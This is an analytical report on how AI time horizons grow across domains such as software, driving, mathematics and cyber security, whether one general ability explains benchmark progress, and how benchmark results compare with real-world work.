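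Growth did not clearly fall below an exponential rate in any of the domains, and in some it may have been faster. METR concluded that even where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. An increase from two minutes to a 40-hour working week requires about ten doublings, which would take three and a half years at four months per doubling or five years at six months.

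### Driving

For driving, METR used a different method, counting an hour without a disengagement, when the driver takes over from the system, as success on an hour-long task. The distances came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines drivers' reports with data from two tracking apps. METR gave city and motorway miles equal weight and converted them to time at 30 and 60 miles an hour, respectively.

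If a self-driving system has the same chance of failing in every minute, its 50% horizon is the average time between disengagements multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69. A car that averages 30 city miles between disengagements drives for an hour on average, so its horizon is about 42 minutes. Ord's half-life model also assumes a constant failure rate. METR didn't need to assume a β for driving, because engineers already judge such systems by the average time between failures.

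The system's horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, it would double three times in five years, an eightfold increase. If it doubled every four months, it would double 15 times in the same period, increasing by a factor of nearly 33,000. If the slow rate had been typical of driving, this would be the clearest evidence that some domains improve at a very different pace from software.

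But Tesla's system was probably not the best one. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for a comparison. Since 2017 it has claimed thousands of miles between interventions, without making clear what that figure covers. Taken at face value, 3,000 miles in a city would mean a 50% horizon of about 69 hours in 2017, eight years before the study. The software trend follows the best model from any developer, whereas the driving trend follows one company's product, which customers may use mainly where they expect it to work. The 20-month figure is therefore better evidence about Tesla's progress than about progress in self-driving generally.

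A 50% horizon is also an odd way to judge a car. A system that fails once an hour on average can drive for less than four seconds with a 99.9% chance of no failure. Passengers care about reliability at this level, and a system can double its 50% horizon many times before anyone would let it drive alone.

### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On METR's software suite, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time task length doubles. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if this factor was below 1.28 (a β of 0.25) for more than half of the models.

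Length only weakly predicts whether models answer questions about videos correctly. On Video-MME, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths are one minute and 45 minutes, β, which measures how steeply success falls with length, is only about 0.15. At that rate, accuracy would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, although the benchmark has none longer than an hour. On LongVideoBench, GPT-4o even did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 seconds to a minute.

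Long videos might contain long stretches irrelevant to the question, so METR tried measuring only the part needed to answer it. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, whose creators had marked the relevant segments. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of segment length (95% interval from a 2.1-point fall to a 0.3-point rise). METR suspects that the questions need about the same number of steps however long the video is. A person who can skip through an hour-long video also doesn't need an hour to answer a question about it.

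Price was no better at predicting success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with the fees that clients paid for them, the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to the fee. This surprised the researchers, because the jobs look similar to the software tasks on which human time predicts success well. They advise against calculating a "task value horizon" and suggest reporting the share of the total fees that a model earns.

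On GPQA Diamond, the relation between length and difficulty weakened as models improved. GPT-4 Turbo did clearly worse on questions that took experts longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well on those as on quicker ones. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, its few failures may come from errors in the answer key or gaps in its knowledge, neither of which has much to do with length. The fitted curve is then so flat that a small change in score greatly changes the estimated time horizon. METR dropped models from the chart when the slope of their curve, β, was below 0.25.

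Time horizons in chess are a poor guide to what computers can do in other work. Tamay Besiroglu estimated that on a chess scale, programs of the early 1990s would already have had horizons of hours or days, and modern ones would have horizons of decades. Epoch AI considers the modern figure probably false, because nobody has measured how well people play with decades to think, and the conversion from playing strength to time is speculative. But even roughly correct chess horizons would have been useless for predicting when computers could do office work. Programs beat the best human players at chess in 1997, but not at Go until 2016 or at poker until between 2017 and 2019, although all three are competitive games with clear rules.

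### Which domains have benchmarks

METR warns that its choice of domains may have favoured those with fast progress. Benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and easy to score, which also makes it easy to train a model on similar tasks. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks where they expect models to improve within months, since they have little reason to publish a test on which every model will score zero for five years.

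This matters most for the domains with the shortest horizons, because METR had too few of them to tell whether such domains tend to catch up or stay behind. The benchmarks test almost none of the main skills used in management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expected real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks in every domain, but it could not tell whether they would be harder by a constant factor, which would delay the trend, or would also show slower growth, which would widen the gap every year.

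Incomplete leaderboards can distort the growth rate too. The earliest model on the LiveCodeBench leaderboard was Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model of the same generation, would probably have done much better. Starting the trend from a weak model makes later progress look faster. Some leaderboards also mix results from different scaffolds, so what looks like a better model may be the same model with better software around it.

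### Cyber security

The July study included no cyber benchmark, although METR's suite contains some security tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has since estimated horizons on a private suite in which agents find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks, and specialists estimated how long the others take. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

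In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for models released since late 2024. The change shows how sensitive such estimates are when only a few models are available, although the second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI calculated that METR's 80% software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months over about the same period.

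Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both cyber trends by a wide margin. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend in September 2025, a doubling every 4.7 months would have brought the 80% horizon to about 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the suite's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and also on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. Six tasks are too few to establish a horizon, especially as experts have rarely timed themselves on them and the longest takes only 12 hours. AISI could not say whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

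Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the break without using task lengths. It combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single score for each model, a version of Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI). The Mythos Preview version released to selected partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Claude Opus 4.6 was only about one month ahead of the software trend by a similar measure, so Mythos Preview is a much stronger candidate for a jump.

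Mythos Preview's lead seems to have been mostly in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a weakness in a program. It was far better at this than earlier models, and most of the benchmarks in the index test it. Its advantage in finding weaknesses, which attackers have to do first, is harder to establish. Reports of serious weaknesses from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million of computing credit to look for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same funding. When the developers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

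Part of the improvement also came between two versions of the same model. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5, and the April version was much better. In AISI's tests, the April version completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to take over step by step. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on the easier range and three of ten on the harder one, which no model had completed before. Someone comparing only publicly released models would see a single jump, not how the ability grew during training.

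Other researchers have found similar growth rates but very different levels. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used five public benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months, but a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. In a later note, Peters listed the study's limits, including that each model had only one attempt at each task, but the human times may explain more of the low horizon. Many were based on hacking competitions, where the organisers record the fastest team's time. An ordinary expert would take longer, as Peters acknowledged in reply to a reader, so these records make the tasks look too short.

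Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, later worked with ten security professionals on 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of about three hours. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) quotes the firm's figure as 3.2 hours, "roughly half a working day of professional offensive security work".

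Going from six minutes to three hours takes five doublings, but only about eight months separate the two sets of models. At the rate Lyptus found, eight months should bring fewer than one and a half doublings. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the tasks, the number of attempts and how the researchers estimated human time, even though the two growth rates nearly agree.

The token limit affects the level almost as much. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase is 1.8 doublings, equal to ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate. AISI's estimates similarly understate what the newest models can do, because it limits them to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, they solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

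| Estimate | Human times | Doubling time | Horizon of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | Largely from competition records | about 5 months | 6 min at 50% |
| AISI, November 2025 | Timed experts for over a third of tasks | 8 months | – |
| AISI, February 2026 | Same suite | 4.7 months since late 2024 | – |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | Ten professionals took part | 5.7 months since 2024 | about 3 h at 50% |

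AISI has since turned to harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route that its builders deliberately left open. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

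The change from no successes to all successes is striking, but it doesn't provide a horizon. Without a human baseline, nobody can say how many doublings separate GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, and a modest improvement in each step can steeply raise the success rate on a long chain of steps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. These are the models' own running times, and the better model is faster. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack.

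### Mathematics after the AIME

By late 2026, the best models could solve nearly all the problems in Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. METR had listed it among possible extensions because its ceiling was much higher than that of the other question-and-answer tests. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the 50 original Tier 4 problems in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

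Turning these scores into a horizon would require a human time for each problem, which is very hard to define. A specialist may see within an hour how to solve a problem that would take another mathematician weeks of reading. The problem would look short if only specialists were timed, but times for mathematicians in general would mostly measure how long they take to learn the field. METR faced a milder version of this difficulty with the AIME, where the length of the hardest questions changes by a large factor depending on the choice of contestant. On research problems, so many people might fail that dividing the time spent by the success rate would give an almost arbitrary estimate.

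An assumed slope (β) can't replace the missing times either. In log-odds, the rise from 5% to 97.6% is about 6.6 units. A β of 0.6 would imply 11 doublings in 14 months, or one about every five and a half weeks. If the horizon in mathematics was still doubling every three months, as on the mock AIME, β would have to be about 1.4. Both values are possible, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is closer. The two scores are also not fully comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and some faulty problems may have lowered the earlier score. The later score is only one problem out of 43 short of perfect, and the formula gives an infinite horizon for a perfect score.

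FrontierMath therefore supports METR's finding that AI was improving quickly at mathematics, but it doesn't show whether AI was still improving faster at mathematics than at software. It also provides little evidence about longer mathematical work, such as choosing a question or developing a theory, because every problem has a definite answer that somebody already knows.

### Which findings from July 2025 still hold

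The finding that horizons grow exponentially, but at different levels in different domains, has held up best. METR still made this claim on its public tracker in September 2026, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The cyber security estimates, which used new tasks and different experts, also support the finding. Their recent doubling times of 4.7 to 5.7 months are within the range METR found for mathematics, science and programming, though longer than the 3.6 months for software in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Cyber security horizons may have started growing faster with Mythos Preview, in which case those doubling times are already out of date.

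The two-year lag in computer use is much less certain, because METR's series ends in 2025 and the original OSWorld could not have measured the trend for long. If the 109-second horizon in the worked example doubled every four months, it would reach 29 minutes after 16 months, more than ten times the length of a typical task in the benchmark. With a β of 0.6, agents would then solve about 89% of the tasks, well above the human rate of 73%. After that, researchers could hardly use the test to distinguish further doublings from a halt. To show whether computer use is catching up with software, researchers would need computer tasks that take people hours, with timed human attempts and a separate result for each task.

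The evidence is weakest for the slow growth in driving. It comes from one company's product in 2025, and a fair comparison would need the time between failures for the best system on the road, measured the same way each year.

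## Whether different growth rates mean separate capabilities

Domains can differ in level and growth rate even if one general ability drives all of them, so the differences METR found don't by themselves show that capabilities have separate causes. Benchmark scores suggest that much of the progress in language models has a shared cause, and that models also have specialities that depend on what each developer trains for. It is still unclear how much of this shared progress comes from a single ability and how much comes from developers working on all domains at once.

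### One ability behind unequal trends

The simplest equation in which a single ability drives every domain is:

log2(horizon in domain d) = a_d + b_d × θ(t)

Here θ(t) is the general ability of the best AI systems at time *t*. The number a_d sets the starting height of the domain's trend, and b_d is the number of times the domain's task length doubles for each unit increase in θ. Two domains with the same b have parallel trends on a logarithmic chart, however far apart they start. A domain with a smaller b has a flatter trend.

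A small b may simply mean that length adds a lot of difficulty. If doubling a task's length adds one unit of difficulty in mathematics and two in web use, then a two-unit rise in θ doubles the mathematics horizon twice and the web horizon once. Nguyen and Fithian found the same kind of variation within software, in the flat range between about two and 30 minutes.

The equation has two adjustable numbers for each domain, the same as a straight line, so it can reproduce any set of straight trends, including METR's, if θ rises steadily. An equation with a separate ability for each domain can do the same. Straight trends therefore don't help decide between the two equations, and the useful evidence comes from departures from those trends.

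The table shows three invented domains, loosely modelled on software, computer use and driving, and the time each needs to reach a 40-hour horizon. The last column covers the case where θ jumps today by enough to give domain A three extra doublings.

| Domain | Horizon now | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months to 40 hours | Months to 40 hours after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 4 months | 4.3 | 17 | 5 |
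| B | 2.4 minutes | 4 months | 10.0 | 40 | 28 |
| C | 2 hours | 20 months | 4.3 | 86 | 74 |

Domain B also gains three doublings from the jump, but domain C gains only 0.6 because its b is a fifth as large. Three doublings in domain A equal 12 months of growth in θ, so all three domains reach 40 hours 12 months earlier and the gaps between their dates stay the same. The dates still span almost six years, although the cause was sudden and shared. Someone who saw only these dates might conclude that progress was gradual and that each domain had its own causes.

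A lasting increase in θ's growth rate would bring the dates closer together. If the rate doubled, the domains would reach 40 hours after about 9, 20 and 43 months. A single jump would have to equal 86 months of growth at the current rate to bring all three past 40 hours at once, and it would multiply domain A's horizon by about three million.

Real driving data fit this equation poorly. If one ability affected software and driving equally strongly, the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length would rise at the same rate in both. In software, three doublings a year with a slope of 0.6 add about 1.8 to the log-odds each year. A car with a constant chance of failing in every minute has a slope of about 0.96 near its 50% horizon, so Tesla's 0.6 doublings a year add slightly less than 0.6. The steeper slope reduces the difference in growth from fivefold to threefold but doesn't remove it.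 Tesla's system is also a separate product trained for driving, so a better language model doesn't lengthen its horizon unless carmakers adopt the methods behind that model.

### How much one number explains

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the idea of a single ability to benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the equation behind it:

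predicted score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on the benchmark respond to capability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible combinations, but some models share benchmarks and so link the others indirectly, which lets the index compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

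Ho and colleagues used one number to describe each model for simplicity, though they don't believe it describes a model fully. The equation still works fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

Principal component analysis measures more directly how much a single dimension explains. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variation. All its weights were positive and most were similar in size, so it resembles an average of all the benchmark scores.

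Other analyses found a larger share. It was nearly 80% in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models but only ten benchmarks. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), one component explained 80% of the variation among 14 models on 950 metrics, compared with 9% in shuffled data. The remaining 20% was larger than measurement error, but it was spread over many small components, with no sign of a second broad ability.

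The number of factors depends partly on the choice of tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, roughly comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. The *ADELE technical blog* cites such conflicting results as a sign that AI benchmarks don't meet the requirements of factor analysis. One requirement is that the tests cover nearly all the relevant abilities, which psychologists took decades to achieve for people. Ten similar benchmarks will produce one strong factor whether or not a general ability exists.

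Even when a factor is strong, we can infer little about its cause. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AI*, stresses that in psychology, general intelligence describes the correlations between abilities and not simply how many abilities there are. AI abilities can be correlated just because they all improve over time. Suppose that ten domains have entirely separate causes, but that the horizon in each doubles every four months and individual models scatter around each trend by about half a doubling. If the models were released evenly over four years, the results in any two domains would have a correlation of 0.98, and one component would explain 98% of the variation. If they were all released within four months, the correlation would fall to 0.25 and the component would explain about a third of the variation.

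Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its table of benchmark correlations. The median correlation between the rankings of models on two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The page's description of its method reverses these last two figures, but the difference between them is small either way. However, METR's chart covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models from such different years in the same order. To distinguish a general ability from general progress over time, researchers would have to compare models of about the same age.

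### From index points to doublings

Time horizons give a partly independent check on the index. Epoch AI only uses benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, so METR's horizon, which is a length of time, can't be one of its inputs. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had measured. When they tested it on the rest, the line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for predictions from single benchmarks.

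When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. Naam states the same rule for the 80% horizon in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, although he disputes that it is a good guide to real work. The line fitted by Ho and colleagues implies nearly the same rate, with one doubling for every 0.19 units on their original scale, or about 4.5 ECI points.

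The rule has passed one test on a new model. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index that includes results from its internal benchmarks. AB Statistical Consulting, in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, read the values off a published chart and found that they explained more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% horizon. The fit predicted horizons of 40.3 hours at 50% and 5.5 hours at 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. The 50% figure is beyond the range of METR's suite. Naam gives METR's 80% result as four hours, so the 80% prediction was too high by less than half a doubling.

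That is a good prediction, but it doesn't show that a single ability underlies every domain. The index relies heavily on programming and mathematics, so a link with software horizons may only mean that one set of programming tests predicts another. Two quantities that have grown steadily for years also correlate highly, even without any direct connection.

The number of index points per doubling may also have changed. On Epoch AI's index, o1 scored 16.5 points above the original GPT-4. Its horizon was 3.3 doublings longer on METR's corrected figures, which works out to about five points per doubling. From o1 to GPT-5.2, the index rose by only 10.6 points while the horizon grew by 3.2 doublings, or about 3.3 points per doubling. If b were constant, the two rates should match. Software ability may have improved faster than the other abilities in the index, but the errors are large enough to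 account for most of the difference. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and METR has probably overestimated the horizons of the strongest models.

### The acceleration of 2024

A shared cause should also produce shared changes of rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for them in four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
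- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine learning problems

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, another was a line that could bend, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models (models that work through a problem in text before answering) and other models. The other five curved upward in various ways. To compare the curves, they fitted each one to the data up to a certain date and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. The method tests forecasting, so a complicated curve doesn't score better just for following past data closely.

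The ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index had all accelerated. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted them best. Reasoning models started above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

The higher starting point of reasoning models is the best candidate so far for a jump in general ability. Epoch AI's table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 in June 2024 and o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, at 136.6 in September. Models without reasoning improved by six points a year, and at that rate the gain would have taken about 13 months. It took 12 weeks, so o1-mini was about ten months early. Using the ends of o1-mini's 90% interval gives a lead of three to 13 months. After that, the best index score rose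 by about 14 points a year without another step of comparable size.

Progress on WeirdML V2 did not appear to accelerate when reasoning models arrived, since a single straight line best predicted the results from before and after. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. If so, WeirdML V2 is a small example of an ability that did not speed up with AI progress in general. But the benchmark had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which is not enough to rule out a modest acceleration.

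The agreement between the other three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. FrontierMath and mock AIME problems contribute to both the ECI and the mathematics index, so the two would tend to move together anyway. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found less agreement between the ECI and METR's horizon. It dated a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the horizon to October. If b were constant, the dates and percentages should have matched, though neither estimate is precise because there were so few leading models.

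Within a few months, developers let models use more computing power to answer each question, trained them to write out their reasoning, and relied more on reinforcement learning. Reasoning at length might improve almost any kind of work, while reinforcement learning may mainly improve performance on the tasks a model practises.

### Checkable answers

Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check whether an answer is right. A program can test code or compare the solution to a mathematics problem with the correct number, millions of times and at little cost, but it can't easily check whether a business plan is sensible or a patient has understood a diagnosis. The three measures that accelerated all concentrate on mathematics and programming, so Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

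Training on checkable tasks could create differences between domains even if every model had a strong general ability. In the equation, it would raise the horizon in software and mathematics by an amount that doesn't come from θ. Because benchmark designers also prefer checkable answers, this increase would look like a gain in general ability in the resulting scores.

METR encountered the problem when it examined Anthropic's unpublished data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR limited its conclusion to well-defined tasks and warned that the index, which measures easily verified work, might overstate the real improvement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence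 METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't judge how far the improvement extended.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus makes a related argument about tools. He attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, automatic verification and other software around the language model. He expects these methods to work best in coding and mathematics, where formal checks apply. A code interpreter helps little with tasks that have no code to run. Computer use may have lagged for a similar reason, since agents in the OSWorld study often chose the right action but clicked in the wrong place. Better clicking would then lengthen the computer-use horizon without any rise in θ.

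### Differences between developers

Developers' models have recognisable strengths and weaknesses. If one ability determined every score, a model that was better than another at programming would also be better at mathematics. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its general capability predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and the Gemini models did better.

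The same pattern appeared in Epoch AI's component analysis, which was not designed to test for it. Models that score high on the second component do well on computer tasks and other agentic work but badly on vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The component was barely larger than those in random data, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

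Separate versions of the index for each domain give a clearer comparison. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulty of every benchmark fixed and estimates a model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. That five-point difference equals about four months of progress at the recent rate. The method can reveal a sudden gain in one domain, but it can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software over the years, because it scales every domain to grow at the pace of the general index.

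Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had software scores above their general scores and mathematics scores below them. The mathematics gap may be closing. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, it was within one point, equivalent to less than a month of progress. A developer can apparently concentrate on one domain and neglect another without the neglected one falling years behind, either because gains in general ability also improve it or because the developer later works on it too.

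Epoch AI describes these two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" world. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only increase that ability. In the contingent world, the abilities are unrelated and each needs its own work, but developers pay for all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claude's specialisation is slight evidence for the contingent world, as are the large sums developers spend on training tasks for particular industries. However, developers might also spend that money in the deep world if practice in one industry improved performance in others.

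If a developer cut its spending on computer use, its models would soon stop improving at computer use in the contingent world, but in the deep world they would keep improving at it as long as the developer kept improving them at anything.

### Telling a shared cause from separate ones

Four kinds of evidence would help to distinguish one general ability from several separate ones:

| Observation | Expected with one general ability | Expected with separate abilities |
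|---|---|---|
| A model is above trend in one domain | It is above trend in the others, by an amount that depends on b | Its results in the others are about as the trend predicted |
| Progress speeds up | All domains speed up together by the same percentage | Only domains with new data, tools or training speed up |
| Researchers create a test unlike anything in training | Scores follow the general index | Scores lag behind it |
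| A developer trains a model further in one domain | The other domains improve as well | The other domains stay about the same |

Claude Opus 4.6 allows a rough comparison between domains. On METR's software tasks, it was about a month ahead of the trend, measured from GPT-5.2. On the general index, it scored 1.7 points higher than GPT-5.2 after 56 days, but the trend predicted 2.1, so it was about 12 days behind. GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger version that METR's software comparison did not include, already had a slightly higher index score than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 therefore set a record in software but not in general capability. This fits Claude's specialisation in programming, but the uncertainty in either measure is larger than the difference between them.

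Claude Mythos Preview is a more striking case because it was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber security benchmarks, while Marcus, citing a chart by Naam, says it was "not actually far off trend" on the general index. If both are right, most of its gain in cyber security was specific to that domain. But the comparison is incomplete because Epoch AI has published a cyber score but no general score for the early version of the model.

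Repeating these comparisons for every leading model would be more informative than debating one or two. Researchers could calculate how far each model lies above or below the trend in each domain, then check whether models above the trend in one domain tend to be above it in others. Subtracting the trend removes the correlation that comes from newer models being better. This would require results from the same models in several domains, including some that developers care little about. Existing benchmark tables have too many gaps for that, and filling them with estimates based on similar models, as Epoch AI did for its component analysis, could make the domains look more alike than they are.

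An unusual test would avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something odd and has not leaked into training data, to see whether scores on it still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which makes lagging abilities seem more common than they are.

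An experiment could establish the cause directly. A developer would train one copy of a model further on mathematics and another copy, by the same amount, on computer tasks, then test both in those two domains and in a third that neither was trained on. If both copies improved about equally in the third domain, the training would have improved a general capability. If each improved only in its own domain, past models' progress across domains would owe more to developers' work on many separate domains. Researchers outside the large companies could try this with a model whose weights are public, although a small model might generalise less from its training than a leading one.

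## Whether the test results carry over to real work

AI agents do much worse on real work than their time horizons on tests suggest. Whether this gap is growing matters more for the trend than its size, because a constant gap would only delay progress. There is good evidence for a large gap, but the evidence on growth rates conflicts.

### Tidy tasks and messy ones

In a January 2026 critique, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He begins with five differences between test tasks and real ones that METR had listed. A program can score every test task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgments. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, a single mistake seldom ruins the work, and little in its environment changes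 unless the agent changes it.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such differences matter. They listed 16 signs of messiness, such as a scarce resource or the need to coordinate in real time, and counted how many applied to each task that takes people a minute or longer. The average was about three and the highest was eight. They thought writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. Each additional sign lowered the agents' success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted.

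With a slope of 0.6, a fall from 50% to 42% has the same effect as making a task about one and a half times as long. If each additional sign of messiness had this effect, a task with ten signs would be as hard as one with three signs that takes people 14 times as long. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach any given success rate on the messier task a little over a year later. This is an extrapolation, because METR had no tasks with ten signs.

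Witkin points out that no model solved more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks METR should have made this its main result. But those models date from early 2025 or before, and a success rate is weak evidence about a model's time horizon without the lengths of the tasks. The change over time is more informative, and Kwa and colleagues found that success rates had risen about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half. This is evidence for a constant gap, although even the messier half was tidy compared with most jobs.

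Witkin also doubts the measurements themselves. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used, and 21 of those 35 contained public tasks or solutions. METR later found that most models' horizons barely depended on the public tasks, which weakens this objection.

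His objection to how METR paid its contractors is weaker. METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, but it also paid bonuses for success and speed. Suppose a contractor earns $75 an hour and the task takes people two hours on average. Finishing in two hours brings $150 in wages and a $75 bonus for success. Taking three hours adds $75 in wages, but it lowers average hourly earnings and gives up the chance of a further $150 for being the fastest. Working slowly would therefore pay mainly for contractors with nothing else to do. Even if contractors did work slowly, the doubling time would not change if this lengthened all task times by the same proportion.

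### Passing the tests and satisfying a person

Automatic scoring can also pass work that a person would reject. In August 2025, METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed a sample of the code as a maintainer would and found none of it ready to use. It often lacked adequate tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards. Code that passed the tests still needed 20 to 30 minutes of human work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

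METR then ran a larger comparison in March 2026, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Project maintainers reviewed changes written by several generations of AI agents and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. Their approval rate rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR was less sure that the approval rate rose more slowly than that it was lower. If the slower growth is real, it is evidence that the gap between test scores and approval is widening, unlike the result for messier tasks.

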